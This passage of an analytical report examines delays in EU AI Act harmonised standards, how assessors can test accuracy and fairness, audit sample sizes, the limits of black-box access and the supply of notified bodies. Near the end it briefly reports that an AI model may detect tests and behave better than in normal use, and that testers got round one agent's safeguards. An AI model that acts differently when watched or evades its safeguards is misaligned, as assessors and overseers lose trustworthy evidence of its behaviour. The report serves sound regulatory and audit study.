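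In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted shortcuts for finishing the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls them exceptional and temporary. A new drafting group would help to finish the texts. If a draft passed its enquiry, it would be published without a formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that this direct route to publication applies to six of the most delayed drafts, with completion due in the fourth quarter of 2026. It adds that the Commission will now assess drafts before they go to enquiry, so fewer faults should surface at the end.

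### What is still missing

The table lists the remaining standards. "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The numbers and titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards body issued in July. The last column is an estimate based on EN 18286, which took a year to go from enquiry draft to citation.

| Requirement | Draft | Stage | Citation at the pace of EN 18286 |
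|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026; German enquiry ended 11 November | May to August 2027 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry draft of May 2026 | May to August 2027 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | At enquiry stage since 7 May 2026 | May to August 2027 |
| Datasets (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 | A year after the enquiry draft |
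| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 | A year after the enquiry draft |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 | A year after the enquiry draft |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 | A year after the enquiry draft |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 | A year after the enquiry draft |
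| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | No general draft on the July list | Unclear | Unclear |

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) are the enquiry drafts on risk management and logging. The estimate for these drafts is a range because national enquiries can start late. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, opened the enquiry on the risk management draft only on 11 September. The enquiry closed two months later, leaving seven weeks to meet the target of finishing in 2026. EN 18286 took about nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited in August 2027.

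At that pace, a draft that had not reached enquiry by the start of December 2026 would be too late for 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III begin to apply. Skipping the vote could save up to five months, so a draft could in theory enter enquiry as late as April 2027 and still meet that date. But a provider of hiring software would then have almost no time to apply the finished standard. Providers can prepare from the drafts, but the text may change, and they have no presumption of conformity until the standard is cited.

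The row on accuracy and robustness is the most worrying. Early in 2026, Part 2 of the trustworthiness framework covered both. By July, Luxembourg's list showed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, and it included no general standard on accuracy or robustness. JTC 21 may well have moved them to a later part that isn't listed, since the list covers only major standards. Narrower drafts exist, including one on evaluating computer vision. But assessors would particularly like numbers for these requirements, and it is hard to tell from the list where they would come from.

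### Procedures, measurements and thresholds

The European standard for bicycle helmets describes how to drop a helmet onto an anvil and sets a limit of 250 g on the deceleration of the dummy head inside. An inspector who follows it has very little left to decide, whereas the AI standards leave much more to the assessor's judgment.

EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. It supports Article 17, which requires a provider to have written policies on matters such as design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, values it for turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. An auditor could check that a credit-scoring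 company has a procedure for setting an accuracy target, that somebody approved the target, and that the tests took place, but a standard for all sectors can hardly specify the target itself.

The legal benefit of the citation is also slightly unclear. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can give the presumption for Article 17 as well, because it has assessed an international standard for that purpose. Either way, following EN 18286 does not show that a particular system's data or accuracy is adequate.

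The risk management draft also appears to be mainly about procedure. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft requires a provider to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when identifying the characteristics that affect risk. An assessor can check whether the provider did this. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a separate judgment, and a single numerical threshold is unlikely to settle it for both AI used in lifts and AI used to mark exams.

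The cybersecurity draft seems more concrete. It names open-ended code execution as a risk, so an assessor of a system that writes and runs its own code would know to look for controls on it. But the draft doesn't set a test with a pass mark. It may also become outdated quickly. The same paper points out that recent surveys of attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, came too late for the drafters to use.

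Measurements will come mostly from the bias standard, whose title includes "concepts, measures and requirements", and from supporting standards on evaluating image, language and classification systems. These should at least stop two providers from using the same name for error rates they calculate differently. The standards are less likely to set thresholds. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) report that metrics for AI have multiplied rapidly, with no consensus on what score counts as compliance for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability in a given context. They expect much of conformity assessment to depend on expert judgment. One of them works at the Commission's AI Office, so the Commission is almost certainly aware of the problem.

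This is hard to reconcile with the checklist the Commission uses to review standards. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. But it should also avoid interpreting the legal requirements. It is difficult to see how a standard could turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into an objective test without interpreting "appropriate". A standard should also set requirements for the product rather than the company, which a quality management standard cannot do in any ordinary sense. The Commission cited EN 18286 anyway, so it presumably applies the checklist with some flexibility.

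Under a strict reading, the Commission would have to reject a bias standard that let providers set the threshold, which would lengthen the delay. Under a flexible reading, a provider could follow such a standard by choosing a generous limit for the difference in error rates between groups and documenting its reasons well. An authority that thought the limit too generous would then have to disprove conformity, with no figure in the standard to support its case.

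### An example: is the data good enough?

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) show what this involves in practice in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, where they assess software that recognises emotions in faces, a high-risk use under Annex III. The software came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression.

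With no harmonised standard to follow, they used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It works like a long questionnaire and covers six aspects of trustworthiness, of which they examined reliability and fairness. The first version of the system failed at an early stage because its datasets contained too little information about ethnicity, age and other characteristics to assess fairness properly. They adapted the datasets, rebuilt and retested the system, and found that the improved version met the catalogue's criteria for both aspects. They did not conclude that it complied with the Act, because a catalogue of this kind cannot replace the missing standards.

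If the standards on datasets and bias already existed, a notified body assessing the improved system could probably check that the provider had recorded where the images came from, which groups they showed and how it had measured errors, but several decisions would remain.

The assessor would first need to know which population the data should represent. Visitors to a gallery in New York, where the installation appeared in 2018, differ from visitors to one in Lisbon, and the provider may want to sell to both. The assessor would then need to know which groups to check. Age and ethnicity are obvious candidates, but a face partly paralysed by a stroke could also confuse the software, and hardly any dataset will have enough such faces. The assessor would also have to check the labels. The team used an adapted version of another project, FairFace, to label the training images by group. People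 often disagree about which emotion a face expresses, so it is hard to judge whether emotion labels are "free of errors".

Finally, the assessor must decide how much inequality to accept. Suppose the system misreads 14% of all faces in the test set but 20% of the faces of people over seventy. Even if the sample is large enough to trust the difference, the assessor still has to decide whether six percentage points is too much. That gap may not matter in an art installation, but it might matter a great deal in software that a border guard uses to judge whether a traveller is nervous. Two notified bodies could both follow the standard correctly, and one could refuse a certificate that the other would grant.

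A single numerical limit in the standard would make assessments more consistent, but it would probably be either needlessly strict for the gallery or too loose to protect travellers well at border control. Buscemi and colleagues also warn against standardising too early. They suggest that assessors document how they handled thresholds in each case, so that later standards can draw on the record. This is sensible, although the experience will come from the first providers and the people their systems affect. It also depends on assessors sharing their reasoning, which they may be reluctant to do because they are commercial rivals.

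### Who should decide what is fair enough

The basic objection to letting standards bodies decide questions such as how much worse a system may perform for older people is that these are not, or not only, engineering questions. The bodies' experts know how to measure an error rate, but that does not make them especially qualified to decide which differences between groups a society should tolerate, and nobody elected them to do so.

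Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, took a version of this objection to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued that the people who write such rules should work in the open. But JTC 21 publishes no list of participants with their employers and keeps its minutes confidential, and consultants need not name their clients. The group also believes that a few large companies dominate the committee.

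The European Commission had first answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), where it pointed out that transparency is a principle of standardisation and part of the code of conduct. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it went further and accepted a central role for itself before, during and after the drafting. A draft is not law until the Commission has reviewed and cited it, and Parliament and the member states can formally object after the citation. The Commission also opposed applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge.

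That last argument is partly right, because a committee with no AI developers would write poor standards. But companies could stay on the committee and still disclose whom they represent.

On the question of who dominates, the Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the results are on a platform with restricted access, "independents" could include consultants, and a head count does not measure influence. The Commission also admitted that it holds no official figures and that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore cannot check either the group's claim or the Commission's reply, which is a decent argument for publishing the list.

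Groups outside big industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, also takes part. But their resources are modest. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation, and these have to cover standards on everything, not just AI.

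The Commission checks that standards match the law, but says it may not interfere in their technical content. The committee writes that content, but under the checklist it should not interpret the law. A limit on unequal error rates is both a technical value and an interpretation of the law, so it is unclear who should set it. If the committee does not set the limit, the standards body stays within its competence, but the choice passes to the provider, who has the most to gain from a lenient limit.

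The shortcuts of October 2025 strengthen the objection. The Commission mentions the public enquiry as a safeguard because any stakeholder can comment on a draft, but where the members skip the vote, those comments will shape only the next version. An equality body could point out a serious flaw in the bias standard and the Commission might still cite it, so the main protection in such cases is the Commission's own review.

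The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and described that review of standards as meaningful. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. In April 2026, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and lists of participants. Her decision does not settle whether private committees should be making such choices, which was not really a question for an Ombudsman.

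### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems from December 2023, could not cover Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. European standards organisations otherwise prefer to adopt international standards where they can. Certification bodies already offer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, and companies that cannot wait for European standards may be tempted to use it.

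International management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company assesses against its own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A lender might discover that its software wrongly rejects some applicants from a small minority. If those applicants are unlikely to complain, the risk to the lender's objectives may be slight, even though the harm to the applicants is serious. A management system built around the standards' definition could therefore rank the problem low even when the system is working as intended.

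Autischer and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems and not a technical specification for individual AI systems. The same is true of the European standard, EN 18286, but it has the advantage that its drafters built it around the provider's duties under the Act. An ISO certificate may still be useful to an assessor as evidence that a company keeps records and audits itself.

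### What common specifications could do

Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself if the standards bodies have missed its deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if it has not already cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable period. A system that follows the specifications has the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are less voluntary than standards. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

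The missed deadlines are documented, but the condition that no citation is likely within a reasonable period is still in doubt. For accuracy and robustness, there is already a fairly strong case that it is met. Common specifications would also answer part of the objection about legitimacy, because a public institution would make the choice and representatives of the member states would vote on it.

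Common specifications would not produce a consensus on thresholds where none exists. Like JTC 21, the Commission would struggle to set one threshold for uses as different as a gallery and a border post, and would probably have to write separate specifications for separate uses. That might be an advantage, because a short document on error rates in hiring software would be more useful to an assessor than another general standard, and the Commission could consult equality bodies and employers about that use. However, the work would take staff, and a parallel text could discourage the experts who are still drafting the harmonised standards.

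In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, which would help assessors but carry no presumption of conformity, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. But if it rejects a standard on bias delivered in the summer of 2027, it will have only a few months to write a replacement before the rules for hiring and credit systems begin. To have specifications ready for providers by December 2027, it would need to start on the weakest areas early that year, before it knows whether the standards will be adequate.

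## Whether tests can show that a system meets the requirements

Even if the standards arrive on time, someone still has to test each system and decide whether the results are good enough. AI is easy to test in some ways. An assessor can put the same job application through hiring software a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which would be impossible with a human recruiter. It is harder to choose what to measure and to decide what to conclude from the results.

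### From a legal phrase to a verdict

The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices involved in judging whether a system meets this requirement: selecting the metrics, balancing them against each other, measuring them on representative data and setting a threshold. They argue that none of these choices is purely technical, because each affects which errors matter and who bears the risk.

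Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would miss every case. The provider therefore needs at least two metrics: the share of melanomas that the app misses and the share of healthy moles that it flags. Making the app flag moles more readily reduces the first but increases the second. The right balance depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary visit to a dermatologist, which cannot be determined by testing.

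The test data may also differ from what the system receives in use. Photographs from a clinic are probably sharper and more likely to show a melanoma than the ones people take in their bathrooms. Finally, someone has to decide what share of melanomas the system may miss, for example 5% but not 6%.

The law narrows these choices a little. In its request for standards, the Commission explained that accuracy means a system's capability to perform its task, which is broader than the statistic of the same name. Providers must justify their metrics in the technical documentation and give accuracy levels for the groups on which they intend the system to be used. They must also declare the levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to *Article 15*, a page on the European Commission's help site. An assessor can therefore hold a provider to its own figures, but a poor system can still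 meet them if the provider has declared low ones.

*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented its error rates, from those that need judgment, such as whether the provider's thresholds suit the intended use. The yes-or-no questions are much easier to answer, so a hurried assessor will be tempted to spend most of the time on them.

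### A list of 66 checks

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the whole set of requirements into tasks an assessor can carry out. They started from seven principles of trustworthy AI that an expert group had written for the Commission before the Act existed. They added quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which brought the total to 11 requirements. They then divided these into 48 narrower ones and attached 66 verification activities, taken mainly from international standards, an auditing manual and data protection law. Where those sources were too vague, they used research papers.

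Each activity is either a control, which checks a process or a document, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. Each is also classified by whether it concerns the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. For example, confirming that a person can take over from the system is a control on the processes and the product, while checking whether the model's confidence matches its performance is a test of the model.

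Their tables contain 53 controls and only 13 tests. For several of the tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks, the assessor mainly checks whether the provider has run them. Checking that data is encrypted also counts as a test. An assessor could complete most of the list without running the system. This partly reflects the Act, which regulates the provider's organisation as well as its product, but it leaves little evidence about what the system does.

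The treatment of accuracy is particularly thin. The only activity listed for it is calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. This is useful to know but not enough to show that a model is accurate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A later activity covers evidence of performance more generally, but has no metric or pass mark. The authors say they don't mean to prescribe how assessors should verify each requirement.

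A case study illustrates the list with a system under development at Scania, the Swedish lorry maker, to monitor a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks. Some entries describe completed work, such as testing the system with synthetic attacks and running early models under heavy simulated traffic. Others are closer to instructions, such as to monitor changes in network traffic or to provide the detection rate. The case study gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or threshold, so a reader can see what the team should examine but can't tell whether the system is accurate enough.

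The list should still make assessments more consistent, because two notified bodies that use it will at least look at the same things.

### A trial that reached a verdict

Autischer and colleagues reached a verdict on their emotion-recognition software, which sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. Nobody still maintained the original program, so they built a copy that matched its documented behaviour as closely as they could. This copy failed the assessment with the Fraunhofer catalogue. The version that passed had a larger network and more varied training images, which included simulated obstacles such as poor lighting and head coverings.

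| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the improvement may be somewhat larger or smaller than it looks.

The trial's most useful finding was that the original model was barely more confident than a blind guess, even when it was right. Its confidence in correct answers was only about 27%, while guessing blindly among four emotions gives 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is about 1.39. None of this was apparent from the accuracy figures in the documentation, which is a good argument for requiring assessors to run the system.

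It is less clear that the improved version is dependable. Its confidence is about 79% and its accuracy is 68%, so if both figures are averages over the same images, it is overconfident by roughly ten percentage points. The team counted the rise in confidence as an improvement, but higher confidence is better only when it matches the model's accuracy. A calibration test of the kind Buscemi and colleagues list would have checked for this.

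The verdict also depended heavily on the thresholds. The system needed an accuracy of 60% to pass, and the paper gives no reason for that figure. The system would have failed if the minimum had been 70%. On fairness, the team found a gap of 3.56 points between women and men and gaps of up to 7.85 points between racial groups, and judged both acceptable.

For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was 45.61%, more than 20 percentage points below the other age groups. The team couldn't find more training images of older people, and decided that the gap did not prevent certification because older people are not the main audience for the art installation. They added that the gap would have to be fixed before the system was put to other uses. This is reasonable for an artwork, but the provider defines the intended purpose, so it can sometimes make a weakness acceptable by describing that purpose more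 narrowly.

There was also much that the team could not verify. Software had sorted the people in the original images by age, race and gender, so any mistakes it made affect the findings on who was represented. The team had time to assess only reliability and fairness, not the catalogue's other dimensions, such as transparency and data protection. The system's developers also assessed it themselves, and the paper acknowledges that an independent assessor would have provided additional validation.

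A different catalogue might also have led to different questions. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), which describes the team's first attempt, mentions two alternatives, one by the public audit institutions of several countries.

### How many cases a test needs

Even with an agreed metric and threshold, a test can be too small to show that a system meets the threshold. Suppose a provider wants to show that its system makes errors in fewer than 1% of cases. A hundred correct answers in a row would be weak evidence, because a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would have a 37% chance of producing them.

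To be 95% confident, the tester needs a run so long that a system with a 1% error rate would get through it without a mistake at most 5% of the time. For *n* independent cases, this means

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The provider therefore needs 299 cases with no errors, or 473 with at most one error. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would have only a 22% chance of getting all 299 cases right.

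Comparing two groups takes many more cases. Suppose that the true error rate is 2% in one group and 3% in the other. The tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). The usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

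The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. If the second group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 190,000 people to contain enough of its members. The tester could look for group members directly, but would need to know who belongs to the group, which is often sensitive information.

Large gaps are much easier to find. Detecting a difference between 2% and 6% takes only about 370 cases per group. A test of ordinary size can therefore catch severe discrimination, but if it finds no difference between two groups, there may well still be one too small for it to detect.

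Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, found something similar when they simulated audits with real American data. One of their models predicted which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend. In one comparison, its true rates of positive predictions for Black and White people differed by seven percentage points. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, the gap was reversed, so an auditor would have concluded that the model disadvantaged the group it actually favoured. The same happened in 25% of samples of 500 people. Such reversals were very unlikely when the model was highly biased.

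### When fairness measures conflict

A bigger sample doesn't help when two sensible measures of fairness are incompatible. Suppose a lender uses software to predict which applicants will default, and rejects them. The base rate, the share of applicants who would default, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The groups fare equally well on two measures. The software's precision is 80% in both, meaning that 80% of the people it rejects would have defaulted, and its miss rate is 20% in both, meaning that it fails to catch 20% of future defaulters.

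| Of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and the software rejects them | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, but the software rejects them | 100 | 40 |
| All rejected applicants | 500 | 200 |
| All applicants who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Share of good payers rejected (false-positive rate) | 20% | 5% |

A person who would repay the loan is therefore four times as likely to be turned down in group A as in group B.

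The software need not contain any mistake for this to happen. Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and it takes only a few steps to derive. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* would default. If *FNR* is the miss rate, the software catches *pN*(1 − *FNR*) of them. These true positives make up a share *PPV*, the precision, of everyone it rejects. The number of false positives must then be

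*pN*(1 − *FNR*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV*

Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would have repaid gives the false-positive rate:

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must also differ, unless the software never rejects a good payer or never catches a defaulter.

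Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the tool's precision and miss rate were the same for both groups, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

A provider can equalise one measure across groups only by making another worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the false-positive rate is 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in another. Lowering the threshold for the second group raises its false-positive rate to 26.9% and cuts its miss rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, close to the first group's 28.2%. Both error rates are then almost equal across the groups, but the first group is no better off. The formula also implies that precision in the second group drops from 68.5% to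 about 54%, so nearly half of the people the system flags in that group are false positives.

The same work suggests choosing the measure according to how the system is used. Equal miss rates may matter most in a screening test that only leads to a second look, while equal false-positive rates may matter most when the decision is whether to detain someone. Calibration matters most for a score that a doctor interprets.

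*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) contains a stronger objection to relying on false-positive rates, which is that a group's rate can fall just because more low-risk people join it. If the lender's advertising attracted 500 very safe applicants from group A and the software accepted them all, the group's rate would fall from 20% to 10%, but the 100 good payers whom the software had wrongly rejected would still have no loan. This is a convincing reason not to treat equal false-positive rates as proof of fairness. It doesn't show that a large difference is harmless, and an assessor who found one would still want an explanation.

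The Act requires providers to report performance for particular groups but does not specify which measure of fairness should be equal across them. A notified body can check that the provider calculated its chosen measure correctly and gave a sensible reason for choosing it. If the provider equalised precision and the assessor would have preferred equal false-positive rates, further testing will not resolve their disagreement.

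Good results for every group can also hide arbitrary decisions about individuals. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. A lender that retrained its model from a different random starting point might reject different applicants. The paper recommends that providers retrain the model several times, keep the versions with similar accuracy and measure how much they disagree about each case. If six out of ten versions would reject an applicant and four would accept her, a person should probably review the application.

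They argue that this would help providers comply, because the Act refers to performance for "specific persons" as well as groups. This may read too much into the phrase, since a provider can hardly report a system's accuracy for applicants it has not yet encountered. Still, the test is good, and it takes little computation for the small models that many lenders use.

### What an assessor can learn from outside

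In black-box testing, the assessor sends inputs to the system and looks only at the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access. Black-box testing produces direct evidence about the system, and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design.

Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that black-box tests are useful but show how much more an auditor can do with wider access. The basic weakness of these tests is that they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. For example, hiring software might work normally except that it rejects anyone whose CV mentions a certain trade union, a pattern it learned from past recruiters' decisions. An assessor could test it on 30,000 CVs without including one that mentions the union.

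With white-box access, the assessor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and follow its internal calculations. The assessor can then work out which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of trying changes at random. They can also train the model a little further to see whether unwanted behaviour emerges. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the code, documentation, data and results of the provider's own tests.

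For hiring or credit software, the training data will often be more useful than the weights. In the trade union example, an assessor with that data could count how often past recruiters had rejected members. White-box access does not usually include training data, so an assessor may have to ask for it separately.

Zaccour and colleagues compared three levels of auditor access. Auditors who received only the totals of correct and incorrect decisions for each group could estimate the gaps between groups quite reliably, even after the simulated organisation added some random noise to protect privacy. That is encouraging for simple checks, but an auditor who has only totals must trust whoever compiled them and can't look for problems in smaller groups.

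Auditors who had individual records but no access to the model had to train a replica. This used most of their data, and in the parole case they would have needed about 160% more data to get reliable results. Even auditors who could query the model had difficulty if their records lacked one important feature. Removing unimportant features did little harm, so a provider can protect some personal data without making the audit unreliable, if it knows which features matter.

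Explanation methods seem to offer a way to see how a model reaches its results without all this access. Buscemi and colleagues include two of these methods among their 13 tests. Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, so a rejected borrower might learn that her income raised her score by 12 points and her postcode lowered it by 20. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result. It might show that a melanoma app relied on the ruler a dermatologist had placed beside the mole.

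These methods are good at exposing crude mistakes like that one, but they provide much weaker evidence that a system is sound. An attribution usually explains a single decision, and when two inputs are closely related, there may be several defensible ways to divide the credit between them. If the software never receives an applicant's ethnicity but the postcode is a close substitute for it, the attribution will list the postcode but not ethnicity. A saliency map shows which part of an image mattered, but not why. Some methods explain a simplified copy of the model, which may behave differently from the original.

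The test in the list requires a system to provide explanations that people can understand, using a recognised technique. A provider could pass with explanations that are clear but wrong, so the assessor should check them against the system itself, for instance by changing the postcode and seeing whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Engineers at Scania used SHAP, a common attribution method, alongside logical rules built into the system. Such rules give an assessor firmer evidence, but most systems don't have them.

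### Systems built on general-purpose models

The examples so far have a narrow task and, at least in principle, a correct answer. This is not true of many systems built on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, arrange interviews, write rejection letters and hold a first conversation by chat. An assessor could test the ranking in the usual way. The conversation is much harder to test, because candidates can say anything and the agent can reply in countless ways, some of them discriminatory.

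A company that sells an AI agent may have bought the model from another company, and so may have no weights or training data to show the assessor. By early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

*MARLA*, by Buscemi and colleagues, describes the work involved in testing a Luxembourg bank's customer chatbot for bias. Discussions with the bank's staff increased the number of sensitive categories from seven to eleven, and the customer service team sketched more than a hundred test scenarios in English, French and German. The researchers found no overt discrimination in thousands of runs, but the chatbot's safety filter refused certain requests that mentioned one community and accepted similar requests that mentioned another. They had not designed the test to look for this, which suggests that a slightly different set of scenarios could have missed the problem.

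Another difficulty is that a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. To measure how much this matters, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 models six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers in total.

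The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Gaps between models also widened on this stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

These figures are not error rates for ordinary work, because the questions were selected from those that at least one model had got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters less for software that reads CVs. Individual volunteers or staff who tried the original question in each set were right 90.8% of the time.

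The pattern of mistakes is more informative for an assessor. If answers were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Failing one version of a question was also a weak predictor of whether a model would fail the others.

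The earlier calculation assumed 299 independent cases, so an assessor can't satisfy it by asking one question 299 times. But asking 299 different questions once each shows little about how much any particular answer depends on chance. Testing 299 job applications, each in four versions with four attempts per version, would take 4,784 runs, and someone would have to judge the answers.

Cost and a lack of expertise can limit such tests even for a modest product. Another trial in *MARLA* tested an Italian start-up's agent, which helps companies assess risks to personal data. The agent was not high-risk, but the start-up volunteered it for tests of accuracy and robustness. The start-up had to pay to run the model, which limited the scale of the tests. No data protection experts took part, so the testers had to assume what the correct answers were. They still found significant differences between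 English, Italian and French, and showed that users could initially get round the agent's safeguards. Their comparison of two underlying models was too limited to justify switching from one to the other.

A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, examines more generally how advances in capability could weaken oversight, including audits before deployment. A larger sample does not help if the model behaves unusually well in every test. Tests built from real past applications should be harder to recognise than invented ones, and access to the model's internal calculations may provide clues about whether it has recognised a test. The most direct check is to compare test results with the system's behaviour in use, but there may be no records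 of use before a new system goes on sale.

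## Whether there are enough competent notified bodies

When the AI Act does not let a provider assess its own system, a notified body has to judge the provider's tests and sometimes run its own. Two companies have announced that they are accredited for this work, both only for biometric systems. Whether that is too few depends on how many providers will need an outside assessor, and missing standards increase that number.

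### From application to designation

A company that wants to become a notified body must apply to a notifying authority, the national authority that evaluates, designates and monitors such bodies. It has to apply in the member state where it is established, so it cannot choose a country that processes applications faster. According to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu, only nine member states had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority (which checks systems already on sale) by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline of 2 August 2025. Twelve had taken partial steps, such as naming one of the two or proposing a law, and six had named neither.

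The company must meet the conditions in Article 31. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Omnibus left these unchanged. The company must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, selling or using high-risk systems, and it may not offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. It must also have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data involved and the Act's requirements. It can subcontract some of the work, but its own staff must be able to judge whether the subcontractor did it properly.

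Requiring assessors to be independent makes it harder to find competent ones. Many of the people who understand high-risk systems best work for the companies that build them, and they would have to leave those jobs to become assessors.

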